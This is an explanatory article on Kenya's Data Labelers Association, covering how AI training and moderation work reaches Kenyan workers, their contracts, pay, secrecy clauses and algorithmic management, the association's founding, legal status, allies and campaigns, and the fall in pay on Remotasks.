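# The Data Labelers Association and the organizing of AI training workers in Kenya

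## How AI training work reaches workers in Kenya

The Data Labelers Association (DLA) is an organization of Kenyan AI workers who mark up images and text, screen violent or sexual material and correct what chatbots write. Workers launched it in Nairobi in February 2025. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (12 March 2026), an article on the American technology news site 404 Media, describes its campaign for better pay, mental health services and benefits, and for an end to harsh secrecy clauses in workers' contracts. The reporter interviewed the association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, who used to label pornography and write messages as a sex chatbot. The founding president, Joan Kinyua, is also a former labeller. In *Human Capital*, an interview for the AI Now Institute, Kinyua (2026) says the association represents workers including data labellers, content moderators and transcribers.

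### What the workers contribute

Data labelling, or annotation, means marking up images, video, text or sound so that developers can train or test an AI model on them. Citizen Digital's *Can Kenya attract the outsourcing jobs of the AI future?* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, describes how Charles River Analytics, a US robotics firm, bought training work from CloudFactory, a company with an office in Nairobi, so that its unmanned vessels could avoid hitting whales. On a job of this kind, a worker typically looks at pictures of the sea and draws a box around each whale. Software then compares the model's guesses with the workers' boxes and adjusts the model until the two mostly agree, so careless boxes produce an inaccurate model. Developers hold back some of the labelled pictures to check whether the model can find whales in pictures it was not trained on.

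Content moderators review posts, images or AI outputs to decide whether they break a company's rules. A moderator who marks a video of a beating as graphic violence gets it taken down and also produces a labelled example. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* that companies train their automatic detection systems on records of such decisions, so a social network's moderators are also doing AI training work.

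Chatbot developers need people to rate and write replies. If the question is how to treat a burn, a worker may pick the draft answer with sounder advice from a pair, correct an error in a draft, or write a better answer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies more like those the workers preferred. Some of these workers are specialists with graduate degrees, according to GIJN's *Analyzing Job Posting Data to Investigate the African Labor Behind AGI Hype*, in which the journalists Kathryn Cleary and Marché Arends explain how they investigated the trade. Kinyua told them that a doctorate makes no difference to an annotator's pay.

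The term "data worker" covers anyone paid to do such work, whatever their contract. The occupations overlap. In a survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 18 of the 78 people who called themselves moderators had also labelled data.

### From the client to the worker

A carmaker may want every pedestrian outlined in a batch of street photographs. The carmaker is the client, the company that buys the work. It writes the instructions and agrees a price with a supplier, but seldom deals with the people who do the outlining. One of the largest suppliers is the US company Scale AI, whose clients include OpenAI, Microsoft and the US Defense Department, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), another AFP report. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told the news site Rest of World, in an article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces in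 part, that staff of big companies sometimes cannot tell him how many workers they have.

The photographs may go to a business process outsourcing (BPO) firm, which hires people to do the client's tasks. The firm's name is on the employment contract, which makes it the legal employer. It sets the workers' wages but has to fund them from what the client has agreed to pay. The firm knows who the client is, but its contract with the client often forbids it to say.

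AI training work may also reach Kenyan workers through a task platform, a website that offers paid tasks to people who register as self-employed. Remotasks, a subsidiary of Scale AI, is the best-known example in Kenya. The platform sets a price for each task, and the worker, who formally has no employer, can accept or decline it. Most digital workers in Kenya count as independent contractors, according to the World Economic Forum and Geneva Graduate Institute's *Trade and Labour* (2025), and contractors have no claim to the minimum wage, paid leave or collective bargaining that the law gives to employees. In a dispute, Kenyan courts can look beyond this classification and may ask whether the worker is part of the company's core business or depends mainly on one platform for income.

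A worker may see little more than a screen with pictures and instructions. Digital Humanities Now, in a text on Asia's work, explains that labellers often do not know what they are working on, because the job has passed through a platform, a subcontractor or both. Kinyua complains of clients, "They do not know me. I do not know them."

Even the job title can mislead. Some outsourcing firms describe their business as call centres, and Pidoux and colleagues report that people with contracts as "customer service representatives" may spend their days moderating or labelling. *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) describes how James Oyange, one of the study's co-authors, arrived at a Nairobi office tower at 25 expecting to answer customers' calls, and learned only after starting that he would be screening violent content for social media companies.

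When workers complain, clients argue that they are not the direct employer. Meta, which owns Facebook, made this argument about Facebook moderators at the outsourcing firm Sama. In 2024 a court ruled that the moderators could still sue Meta in Kenya.

Some AI training work reaches Kenyans through almost no intermediaries. The Decoder, summarizing another Rest of World report, describes Chinese AI companies that recruit Kenyan students through WhatsApp to label video, pay them over the mobile money service M-Pesa and give them no contract. Workers who aren't paid therefore have no employer to name in a complaint.

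### Office contracts and piece rates at home

Sama, a San Francisco company, was the best-known employer of office workers. It had more than 3,000 workers in Kenya in 2025, according to Fairwork (2025), a University of Oxford research project that scores companies on working conditions. New workers started on a training contract of at most ten days, then moved to a fixed-term contract that matched the length of the client's project. As of October 2025, Sama gave these workers no permanent contracts, even after years of service, and paid no severance when it let a contract lapse. Between contracts they went "on the bench", waiting without wages for a renewal that might not come. Fixed-term staff did get paid leave and private health insurance. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported on 9 November 2026 that Sama was winding down and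 liquidating its assets.

In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 15 of the 63 people who answered a question about contract length had contracts of under three months, 22 had six to twelve months, 14 had more than a year and seven had no contract. Fourteen of the 15 shortest contracts were at Sama. But 20 of the 55 people who described their renewals had gone through three or more, so a short contract was often part of a longer job. The African Content Moderators Union distributed the questionnaire through its network, and most respondents were former moderators who were out of work. The answers describe office work and probably overrepresent people who were unhappy with it.

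People who work from home are usually paid per accepted task, however long the task takes. Cleary and Arends investigated Mindrift, a platform that pays this way. Most of the workers they spoke to had waited months for a first task, and a smaller number had lost access to their accounts without explanation, some while Mindrift still owed them money. Mindrift kept advertising during this time, but the two journalists could find only 144 distinct jobs among the 5,770 postings they collected. They argue that the platform recruits so many people to show clients a large available workforce, which costs it little when it pays only for finished tasks. The postings show that Mindrift advertised the same jobs repeatedly, but the journalists base their claim about its motive on outside researchers and on what Mindrift's blog says about its "talent pool".

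Home workers also pay for their own internet and electricity, which an employer would cover in an office. Kenya's energy regulator recorded an average of more than nine hours of blackouts a month in 2024–2025. Workers on piece rates earn nothing while a blackout stops their work.

The two arrangements overlap. CloudFactory is an outsourcing firm, but in 2025 it had 130 staff and 3,000 freelancers. By June 2026 it was offering three- and six-month contracts on new projects, according to *Life After Meta* (2026), which the wage research organization WageIndicator published after a survey with the DLA. In both arrangements, workers bear the cost of gaps between projects, whether they are office workers on the bench or home workers with no tasks on their screens.

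### Management by software, and secrecy

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign tasks, measure speed and accuracy, and penalize or remove workers. Workers on a task platform may have no human manager. Pidoux and colleagues distinguish outsourcing firms, where people manage the workers, from platforms, where algorithms do.

*How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (AlgorithmWatch, 2026) draws on confidential accounts from moderators in Nairobi, who say that outsourcing firms score them on tasks per hour, accuracy, decision speed and idle time. Those scores affect shifts, bonuses and contract renewals. A moderator from Tigray, in Ethiopia, described losing bonuses over ambiguous posts about the war there, because the system required the same quick yes or no on these as on any other post. The accounts are anonymous and the article does not give the number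 of respondents, but they are consistent with what Fairwork found at Sama, where supervisors walked the floor and software set daily targets from the team's average output. Sama introduced the software to keep targets within normal working hours. It may have had that effect, but a target based on the average also rises when people who fear for their contracts work faster.

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract term that forbids workers from discussing their work or its client. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 42 of 63 respondents named strict confidentiality as a problem, and 52 said they feared reprisals for speaking up. This makes organizing harder, because people who may not describe their jobs have trouble finding out who shares their grievances. The problem came up in November 2026 at the online launch of Data Workers United, an international network that cites the founding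 of the DLA as an inspiration. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reports that one participant asked how to begin where no community exists yet. A Kenyan worker advised looking for people who are going through the same thing.

### Why the work came to Kenya

Kinyua says technology companies find "cheap, quality labor" in Kenya because it has many young people who are well educated, speak English, have good internet access and cannot find jobs. Employers give much the same reasons in kinder words, and add that rising wages in India and the Philippines are pushing clients to look elsewhere. English matters more in this work than in most export trades because much of the moderation serves English-speaking markets.

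Good internet is found mostly in Nairobi. Only 23.8% of Kenyan households have internet access, and internet use ranges from 64.7% in the capital to 9.1% in West Pokot, in the north-west. allAfrica's *Remote Work 2.0* (2026) cites an International Labour Organization survey in which 44% of online freelancers lived in Nairobi.

The other is unemployment. Fairwork cites a World Bank estimate of 11.9% for Kenyans aged 15 to 24, while The Decoder gives 67% for young people in July 2025. The gap almost certainly comes from different definitions. The standard measure counts only people who have no work at all and are looking for it, so a graduate who sells phone credit by the road counts as employed. The share of informal work is a better guide. TV47's *Inadequate legal framework exposing millions of Kenyans in digital economy* quotes the official Economic Survey 2026, which puts 83.8% of all employment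 in the informal sector. Kenya lacks formal jobs, so an outsourcing firm that offers a payslip and health insurance looks attractive by comparison.

The government has tried to attract the industry. In April 2024 it dropped a rule that required 30% local ownership of technology companies. It runs two training programmes for online work, Ajira Digital and Jitume, and President William Ruto has promised a million jobs in IT-enabled services. A speech from the Office of the President at the launch of a call-centre company gives the deadline for those jobs as "over the next five years" in one place and as 2026 in another.

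### How many people do it

There is no reliable count of data workers in Kenya. Pidoux and colleagues know of no official database or statistics on data workers anywhere in Africa, and the figures in circulation don't count them specifically. The World Economic Forum and Geneva Graduate Institute put Kenya's digital workforce at 1.9 million. That includes 1.2 million gig workers, among them delivery riders and domestic cleaners who find work through apps.

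Outsourcing figures come closer to measuring this workforce, but they include call centres and contradict one another. In January 2025, Xinhua's *40,000 jobs created in Kenya's business process outsourcing sector* (2025) reported officials' claim that the sector had "recently" created more than 40,000 jobs. Six months later, AFP put the whole sector at about 35,000 employees. The ICT ministry's 2025 figure for jobs created was 19,650.

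Sama and CloudFactory together had a little over 6,000 people in 2025, if all of CloudFactory's freelancers did data work. That is a rough minimum for the workforce, and it is already out of date because Sama is closing. It leaves out every other firm and all the platforms, so the true number could be several times higher. The DLA's vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, told WageIndicator that the association had met and trained around 30,000 workers in six months. That would imply a workforce in the tens of thousands, but the figure comes only from the association.

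### The case for the jobs

AFP reports that roughly a million Kenyans turn 18 each year and that four in five end up in informal, badly paid work. The government's case for outsourcing begins with this shortage of good jobs. According to the Kenya News Agency's *New policy targets 700,000 jobless youth*, Shadrack Mwadime, a senior labour official, presented the Cabinet-approved outsourcing policy as a source of jobs for young people and a framework for protecting them. But Kenya had no law regulating data annotation when AFP reported on the DLA in October 2025.

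Festus Kiragu, CloudFactory's director in Kenya, says AI is creating "lots of jobs" because people still have to instruct the machines and check their output. He even defends content moderation, saying that workers want it because it pays more and that the way to handle the strain is to rotate people out after two months. Rishi Jatania, who runs the Kenyan arm of the call-centre company CCI, concedes that its jobs are entry-level but says people can build a career from them, as he did.

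Jatania was talking about call centres, and the evidence that data work leads to a career is weak. Edwin Mwaura, who had labelled data for eight years when WageIndicator interviewed him in 2026, said that employers outside the field saw no value in his experience. Kinyua objects to the phrase "entry-level" because people have been doing this work for a decade. There is little disagreement, though, that the jobs are needed. AlgorithmWatch and Pidoux et al. both found that workers want the work to continue on better terms.

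It is unclear whether clients would stay if the terms improved. Many in the industry fear that the litigation over Sama will drive clients away. Sama has since cited lawsuits in explaining its liquidation, which gives that fear some support. But this is the company's own account, and by June 2026 it had also lost its contract with Meta and, with it, more than 1,000 jobs.

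## How the Data Labelers Association was founded and what it does

### From a research project to an association

The association grew out of a research project. Ephantus Kanyugi, now its vice-president, had been labelling images for several years when he met Berhan Taye, a Stanford University researcher studying the harms of AI development. In the mid-2025 interview *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, Arets reports that Kanyugi had put up with long unpaid hours and webcam monitoring, and realized only through Taye's project that these conditions were unlawful.

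Kinyua tells a similar story in *Data Work Under Big Tech Is A Form Of Modern Slavery*, Kalia's interview with her for the Indian news site BehanBox. At Sama, she objected when a team leader threatened to isolate people whose work was poor. She says her quality score then dropped from 100% to 56%. She left for CloudFactory, which later dismissed her for doing the same kind of work for another company. A researcher, probably Taye, hired her as an assistant to interview 50 to 100 people with the same background. Many complained that their skills were useless to any other employer, so Kinyua first thought of creating an institution to retrain them. The researcher thought the problem was bigger than skills and encouraged her to form a body that could speak about working conditions as a whole.

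At the end of 2023, Kanyugi and nine other data workers formed a collective. They spent 2024 talking to other data workers and explaining the work to the public. Kenyans were already debating gig work, but the debate was mostly about ride-hailing drivers.

In August 2024 the group attended a workshop in Nairobi with content moderators from Essen, Germany. According to the German NGO SUPERRR Lab's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions*, the lab organized the workshop with the Kenyan NGO Siasa Place and Germany's development agency, GIZ. Some of the German visitors sat on works councils. Employees at a German workplace can elect such a council, and the employer must negotiate with it over matters such as working hours and health protection. The Essen workers had won breaks away from the screen and special glasses to reduce eye strain.

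These modest gains impressed the Kenyans because they were so practical. Kinyua, in *Organizing Across Borders*, writes that her group wanted to "replicate even a fraction of their success" and concluded that it first needed legal recognition. The two sides also drew up eight joint demands, including fair pay, which Kinyua, Hänisch and Melake later presented at a conference in Germany (*Am I Not Human?*). The Essen moderators stayed in touch and advised the Kenyans while they set up their organization. But no company in Nairobi was legally obliged to deal with a new association, as the Essen employer was with its works council.

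Kinyua says the founders formalized the association at the end of 2024, while co-founder Kanyugi says it was founded in early 2025. It was active before its launch. Pulitzer Center (2024) lists Kanyugi as programmes manager of "Data Labelers Kenya" at a public meeting in December 2024. The association launched on 13 February 2025 under the slogan "Empowering the People Powering AI", with a recorded greeting from Essen.

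### Why the founders did not form a trade union

The founders had wanted to form a trade union. Kanyugi told Arets that this was difficult in Kenya but did not explain why. Kenyan law may explain the difficulty in several ways.

Article 41 of Kenya's constitution gives every worker the right to form and join a union, and the *Labour Relations Act* (2007) sets out the procedure. Under section 12, nobody may recruit members for a new union until two promoters have obtained a certificate from the Registrar of Trade Unions. The promoters then have six months to apply for full registration, according to Kenya's Ministry of Labour. By then, the union needs an office in Kenya and a constitution that meets the Act's requirements. Under section 14, it cannot be registered if another registered union is already "sufficiently representative" of the same workers.

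That condition has held up other groups. A group of domestic workers applied in April 2018, and the Registrar turned them down because other unions already covered the sector. They sued, and Business Daily's *Court allows registration of domestic workers union* reports that a judge ordered the Registrar to accept them but restricted the union to people who work in private homes. Motorcycle-taxi, tuk-tuk and taxi drivers also had to go to court before they got their union in December 2016. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) helped them, and its research on informal workers was a large part of their case. In a slower case recorded by Kenya Law (2013), the official law reporter, the promoters of another union received their first certificate in February 2011 and paid a fee of 15,000 shillings, and their appeal was before a court in December 2013. A group with good lawyers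 can win, but ten labellers paying their own costs had reason to look for something quicker.

People who work from home pose a further difficulty, because Section 33 allows only people employed in a union's sector to vote in it, and task platforms treat their workers as self-employed. This may not rule out a union, since the court in the drivers' case wrote approvingly of informal workers who organize. But the labellers would have had to make that argument, and few of their colleagues knew the law. HIIG's *Mainstreaming gig work in the labour laws in Kenya* (2023), a policy brief, cites a study of 314 gig workers in which 61% were unaware of the country's labour laws and policies. According to the brief, nobody applied these laws to gig work because legislators had written them for traditional workplaces.

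Even a registered union cannot make an employer negotiate until it has enough members there. Section 54 requires an employer to recognize a union that represents a simple majority of its "unionisable" employees, roughly those below management. At Sama in 2025, a majority would have been about 1,500 people. By June 2026, the association had signed up fewer than that across all companies and platforms.

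An employer has to bargain with a union that reaches a majority, and the resulting collective agreement binds both sides. The Act also provides for employers to deduct union dues from wages, and to collect a fee from workers who are covered by the agreement but have not joined. A union can call a strike, but the Act treats a strike as an action by employees, and a lawful one requires seven days' notice from their union after conciliation has failed. Home workers could all log off on the same morning, but if the platform closed their accounts, the Act would not protect them as it does lawful strikers.

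An association has none of these rights. According to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, a report on the launch, the DLA intended to seek collective bargaining agreements with the outsourcing firms, but the firms can refuse even to meet with it. By mid-2025 its leaders were focusing on a voluntary code of conduct for employers, which suits an organization that has no power to compel them.

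Being an association rather than a union has advantages. The DLA could begin recruiting without a certificate, and it can admit office staff, home workers and people between contracts on equal terms. It can also keep its membership list private. A union that claims a majority has to prove it, and an employer that deducts union dues from wages learns who belongs. For people who fear losing their contracts over their membership, this privacy may matter more than any of the Registrar's rules.

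The labellers could have joined an existing union instead. The Transport Workers Union of Kenya has a branch for app-based drivers and riders, and describes itself as the first union in the country to organize platform workers. A branch for labellers would have spared the founders the registration process, but it would still have needed a majority at each employer. The founders would also have had to share control with people from another trade, and it is very important to Kinyua that data workers run the DLA and choose its priorities.

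### Members who stay out of sight

In the week after the launch, 339 people joined. The association had 800 members by about June 2025, and AFP (2025) still gave that number in October. *'A.I. Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), a 404 Media article, puts membership at 870 in January 2026, and WageIndicator reported 1,100 in June. Recruitment therefore slowed sharply after the first few months and picked up again in 2026, when about 230 people joined between January and June. That period included a large public gathering and the layoffs at Sama.

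All these figures come from the association, and outsiders cannot check them because it does not disclose who its members are. If they are right, the DLA is still small. Its 1,100 members would equal less than a fifth of the number of people who worked for Sama and CloudFactory alone in 2025.

Kanyugi's figure of 30,000 counts workers met and trained in six months, not members. At that rate, the DLA would have trained more than 1,100 people a week, as many as had joined it in sixteen months. That seems unlikely for an organization with so little money, unless the total includes people who only followed an online session or belonged to a group chat. WageIndicator, which published the figure, does not say what counted as training.

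The founders had an unusual advantage in recruiting. Kanyugi told Arets that they had all worked as trainers, had together taught thousands of new labellers, and still had their contact details. After that, most growth came by word of mouth. Former trainees already knew the person calling them, which matters in a trade where colleagues may never meet. Kinyua had known Asia, now the secretary general, for years before she first saw his face in 2024. Asia was also known for speaking up at work, and people who remembered him from past projects came to trust him.

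The leaders were wary of recruiting online because they could not tell who might be listening and report a worker to the company, but they do use WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal groups to reach people. According to Kinyua, everyone in the association except herself, Kanyugi and Asia still works as a labeller, so the association still knows what happens on the job.

Most members keep their membership secret because they are afraid of what the platforms would do. Kinyua says that some NDAs expressly forbid workers to join a union. Such a clause would probably fail in court, given Article 41, but someone on a one-month contract has little to gain from testing it. The fear has some basis. One member told Computer Weekly that her employer dismissed her when she spoke up on behalf of others. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* notes that moderators in Turkey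 alleged that a firm working for TikTok fired them for trying to unionize. Kinyua says that no employer has retaliated directly against members over the association, which she attributes to their secrecy.

However, secrecy makes it harder for members to recruit coworkers and prevents the association from showing employers how many of their workers support a demand.

Some workers are also hard to interest in organizing. Asia says that companies look for people between 18 and 23, who often live with their parents and find $200 a month acceptable. He had rent and school fees to pay and quickly understood that it was not enough. Other workers defend the companies because they worry that organizing will drive the jobs abroad.

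### What the association offers, and who pays for it

At the launch, the association promised mental health support, legal help in disputes over pay or dismissal, professional development and public campaigns. When Kinyua listed its work about four months later, she added civic education, meaning teaching workers their rights and helping some of them become leaders. The association also set out to study data workers. Kanyugi wanted to know how many were women, how many had disabilities and which industries they served, so that the association could represent them better.

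The association's resources fall furthest short of its promises in mental health. Kinyua told Kalia in 2026 that the association was looking for practitioners but had no funding to pay them, and wanted the health ministry's mental health taskforce to cover workshops and individual counselling. The subject is also awkward to discuss. Kinyua had panic attacks after a platform closed her account just before her daughter's birthday, and she kept quiet about them because she was afraid that friends would think her mad. The association was reluctant to begin its campaign with mental health but now raises it bluntly with policymakers. It also holds workshops and regular meetings where members can talk, and Kinyua believes that the company of other workers relieves some of the strain. That is plausible, but someone with post-traumatic stress would still need treatment.

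The association also does political work, which costs less. It was in touch with Kenyan politicians and the ICT ministry from the start. In 2025 it joined other groups in opposing a bill to amend the country's business laws. Kinyua says the bill would leave workers able to sue only the outsourcing firm, not the technology company that hired it. The association prepared to present the workers' case at public hearings in parliament.

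The association has been short of money throughout. Unlike a union of its size, it cannot ask employers to collect its dues. "So far, we, as founders, have paid for everything out of our own pockets," Kanyugi said in mid-2025. He was presumably talking about running costs, since three organizations had contributed to the cost of the launch: the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), the AI Now Institute and Turkopticon, a group that supports workers on Amazon's task platform Mechanical Turk. Kinyua admits that the founders underestimated how much support they would need after the launch. She writes that keeping up the momentum took funding, dedicated organizers and a long-term strategy, and she ends her account with an appeal for donors.

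### Allies in Kenya and abroad

Siasa Place was the association's earliest backer. It coached the founders in politics and got them into meetings about tech workers that they could not have entered alone. Mercy Mutemi, a Kenyan lawyer who has sued Meta on behalf of moderators and labellers, taught them about their rights. The founders met the researchers behind the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers investigate and describe their own workplaces, through their German contacts. The researchers joined the association's fortnightly meetings, helped write the invitations for the launch and ran the online side of the event. In the following months the association signed cooperation agreements with Siasa Place and Pollicy, another group concerned with civic engagement and technology.

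Much of what outsiders can read about the DLA comes from its leaders and is published by organizations that want it to succeed. The Data Workers' Inquiry published Kinyua's history of the founding, and AI Now, which helped pay for the launch, published her 2026 interview. These ties are no reason to disbelieve the leaders, but most of this material doesn't include employers' accounts.

Weeks after the launch, Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi died in Nairobi. She was a Nigerian who moderated TikTok content at the outsourcing firm Teleperformance. Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025) lists the DLA among the groups that her death brought together, along with Siasa Place, Techworker Community Africa and the African Content Moderators Union. Facebook moderators at Sama had helped start the union in 2023.

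A wider coalition, the African Tech Workers Movement, brings together labellers, moderators, ride-hailing drivers and delivery riders. In June 2026 it held a press briefing in Nairobi with the DLA and several other groups while governments, unions and employers were negotiating an international convention on platform work in Geneva. The Standard (2026) reports that the coalition wanted the convention to recognize everyone who works through a platform as a worker. It also asked for rules on automated management and protection against unjustified account closures. Asia spoke for the labellers and said the digital economy was being built on "human sacrifice".

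Drivers and labellers have good reasons to campaign together, since software rates both and can cut off their income without explanation. The drivers are also much better known to the Kenyan public. But labellers are more exposed to foreign competition, because a client can send a batch of photographs to Manila the next day, while a passenger in Nairobi needs a local driver. Kinyua accuses Sama of moving work to another country when Kenyans begin to organize. Allies in other countries may therefore be worth more to the labellers than the drivers are. The association belongs to a global alliance with members in the Philippines and the United States, and Kinyua wants closer links with workers in India and Pakistan too. If workers in those countries made similar demands, a company would gain less by moving.

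### The gathering at the Nairobi Arboretum

In February 2026 the association held one of its largest events so far, at the Arboretum, a public park in Nairobi. It wanted to sign up new members and help people tell their stories. Many of the speakers did not give their full names.

404 Media quotes one of them, Angela, who compared the technology companies to the Imperial British East Africa Company, the chartered firm that ran the territory in the late nineteenth century before the British government took over. She said Kenyans had worked under a foreign company then and were doing so again, "at the bottom of the bottom" of the supply chain. She also argued that the industry hides the labellers on purpose, so that AI looks like something automatic that only engineers can understand.

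The comparison is more a rallying cry than an analysis. The chartered company governed people who had no say, whereas a labeller can leave, even if only for worse work or no work. But the comparison fits members' constant complaint that people abroad, whom they cannot reach, make the decisions about their work. Asia makes the same point when he says that AI is really "African intelligence", the phrase that became the article's title. He works on self-driving cars but doubts that he will see one in Kenya in his lifetime.

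### Does naming and shaming work?

The association's leaders believe in "naming and shaming" companies, which Kinyua says has worked. In February 2026, she argued that Kenyan law does not hold technology companies to account. Meta had argued that it could not be sued in Kenya because it was not registered there. Kinyua said the companies do fear bad publicity for their products, so campaigners should name Meta or ChatGPT as well as the outsourcing firm, whose name the public does not recognize.

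This makes sense because the client controls the money and has customers to lose. Publicity also doesn't require a certificate from the Registrar or a majority at any workplace. Three leaders no longer label data for a living, so they can speak publicly while the members stay anonymous. Asia says he is ready to fight any company that takes him to court over an NDA, and Mutemi thinks the company would lose because Kenyan law does not recognize such agreements.

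The best evidence on whether this has worked concerns CloudFactory. When Kinyua worked there, she signed a new contract every month. WageIndicator links the firm's newer three- and six-month contracts to the attention the association had attracted. The longer contracts help the workers who get them, but they are weaker support for Kinyua's argument because CloudFactory is a supplier with no famous product to protect. In mid-2025, while explaining the code of conduct that the association was drafting with government ministries, Kanyugi had already described CloudFactory as willing to offer longer contracts, better pay and travel expenses. Negotiation may have contributed as much as shame, and the firm may also have had its own reasons, such as wanting to keep experienced staff.

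The case of Meta, the company that campaigners named most often, is less encouraging. In early March 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that Sama's workers in Kenya were labelling uncensored and sometimes intimate footage from Meta's camera glasses. By June, Meta had ended its contract with Sama. The timing does not prove that the publicity caused this, but campaigners who embarrass a company cannot control whether it improves conditions or ends the contract, which is often cheaper.

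Kinyua told Kalia that people are afraid the jobs will move, and that the association responds by explaining that the companies care about the work and not about the workers. That may well be true, but it makes the fear more reasonable. Workers also cannot easily shame a client whose name they do not know, so the tactic favours those who have found out that they work for a well-known brand.

Publicity seems to have brought the association meetings, allies and new members, and perhaps one improvement in contracts at one firm. Its leaders do not claim much more. Four months after the launch, Kinyua wrote that "visibility doesn't automatically translate to structural change", and called the launch only a first step. Kanyugi says that as more people learn what data labelling is, it becomes easier to talk to the government and to businesses.

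### How researchers and journalists treat data workers

This kind of publicity depends on workers who are willing to describe what happened to them, often more than once and at some risk to their jobs. By 2026 the association had begun to object to how academics and reporters collected these accounts. It worked on guidelines with Planetary AI, a University of Edinburgh research project that studies the labour, mining and data centres behind AI and plans fieldwork in Kenya and five other countries.

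The two organizations call the result a "corrective toolkit" and scheduled an online discussion for 23 October 2026 to launch it. According to ISOC LIVE's announcement, *Confronting the politics of research and journalism on data work and AI* (2026), data workers had repeatedly been harmed while taking part in academic and media investigations. In the toolkit, the organizations ask researchers and journalists to put trust, care and solidarity first. Kinyua was to chair the discussion, and the speakers were to be her co-founder Dorcus Maundu, DAIR researcher Milagros Miceli and Rest of World deputy editor Rina Chandran.

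Trust and care are easy to agree on, especially when a careless detail in an article could identify someone who has signed an NDA. Solidarity is harder to ask of journalists, who also have to question the association's figures and ask employers to respond to the workers' accusations. The association can benefit from that scrutiny, since a company can more easily dismiss a report that only repeats its critics. Kinyua complains less about sceptical reporters than about the many people who write about AI without ever speaking to the workers. When reporters do speak to them, she wants them to avoid both harming the workers and portraying them as victims.

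## Remotasks and paid tasks done at home for unnamed clients

Kinyua, Kanyugi and Asia, who speak publicly for the DLA, all used to work on Remotasks. They and two other labellers told the American television programme 60 Minutes that they sometimes weren't paid for their work on the platform, according to CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future*. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) recounts that Scale AI launched Remotasks in 2017 to build a worldwide pool of cheap contractors, recruiting first in Kenya and the Philippines.

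### From sign-up to payday

Some Kenyans joined through in-person training courses. In *AI Is a Lot of Work*, Dzieza (2023) interviewed a man he calls Joe, who began running these courses in a Nairobi office building in 2019. Fifty recruits arrived every two weeks. More than half usually dropped out, and the rest went home to work alone.

Others simply registered on the website, as Dzieza did in 2023. He entered his contact details, internet speed and computer model, then had to take an unpaid course and pass a test before he could see any paid work. His course was about labelling clothes in photographs. The test included questions on whether a dress in a picture of a magazine and a blouse reflected in a mirror count as clothing, and both do. A model has only the pixels to go on, and a blouse and its reflection look identical, even though a person would say that the reflection is not a blouse.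 If labellers mark one and not the other, the model gets contradictory examples. Engineers add a rule whenever they run into such a case, and by the time Dzieza reached the paid tasks, the instructions filled 43 printed pages.

People who passed had to wait for tasks to appear in their queue, which could stay empty for days and then fill up in the middle of the night. Victor, who started on Remotasks while at university in Nairobi, woke every three hours or so to check. He once stayed up for 36 hours labelling elbows, knees and heads in pictures of crowds. Workers used WhatsApp groups to announce good tasks and warn each other about bad ones, and Victor held online sessions to show others how to do a new task.

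For some jobs, Scale ran the client's data through its own AI first, and the worker corrected the result. For others, one person labelled the data from scratch and a second reviewed the labels. An inactivity timer returned the task to the pool if the worker left it unfinished for too long. Pay depended on speed and accuracy. MIT Technology Review opened an account in Venezuela, and its reporter earned 11 cents in two hours after completing a tutorial and 20 tasks priced at a cent each.

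Remotasks paid only for accepted tasks, so a worker could finish a task, wait for the review and earn nothing. It sent payments through PayPal on Thursdays, according to its website, as quoted in NTV Kenya's *Remotasks users in Kenya unable to access online gig site* (2024).

Kanyugi told Arets that the company also required him to keep his webcam on and monitored him with tracking software. He did not know whether the company stored the webcam images or what happened to them, and he did not describe what the software recorded. The platform did not need a camera to run its timer or reward speed. It may have used the camera to check that the person at the desk was the account holder, but this is a guess.

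### From ten dollars an hour to 67 cents

Kanyugi found Remotasks in 2020, while still working at CloudFactory, and thinks he was one of the first people in Kenya to join. He earned 10 to 20 dollars an hour at first, and soon gave up the office job and spent 16 hours a day on the platform. Later, he earned 2 dollars for three hours of work, or about 0.67 dollars an hour, which is between a thirtieth and a fifteenth of his early rate.

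This is one man's memory, and he may be comparing a good early project with a bad late one, but other workers describe the same fall in pay. Kenyan annotators told Dzieza that Remotasks paid about 5 to 10 dollars an hour when it arrived and 1 to 3 dollars by the beginning of 2023. Kinyua recalled single tasks that paid 30 to 40 dollars, but she told Kalia that as more people joined, five hours' work earned a fraction of a dollar. Rojas's *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* gives the lowest figure, about one cent for a task that can take several hours, which probably describes the worst tasks.

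Former Scale employees told Dzieza that the company set pay through something like the surge pricing of ride-hailing apps, based on how many annotators were available and how quickly the client needed the data. If a client wanted 10,000 street photographs labelled by Friday and only a hundred people had passed the test, for example, Scale would have to offer enough to keep most of them working late. If two thousand people were waiting, it could offer much less and still meet the deadline, because others could take any task a worker turned down. Joe's courses alone added hundreds of people to the queue.

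Remotasks workers counted as self-employed, so no minimum wage limited how far their pay could fall. In 2020 Scale introduced its own minimum hourly pay, along with bonuses, in an invitation-only scheme called Remotasks Plus, which started in Venezuela and then expanded to other countries. It cut the bonuses at the start of 2021, closed the scheme that April and told workers it had been an experiment.

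Remotasks also lost little when people left. An outsourcing firm has to hire and train a replacement when a trained labeller leaves, but newcomers to Remotasks took the online courses in their own time. At the DLA's launch, Kanyugi told Computer Weekly that companies have no reason to pay more, because when frustrated workers leave "they already have someone in the pipeline". He overstates this a little, since Scale did spend money on courses in Nairobi and on advertising aimed at Kenyans, and experienced labellers make fewer mistakes. But reviewers could catch beginners' mistakes, and Scale did not have to pay beginners for rejected work.

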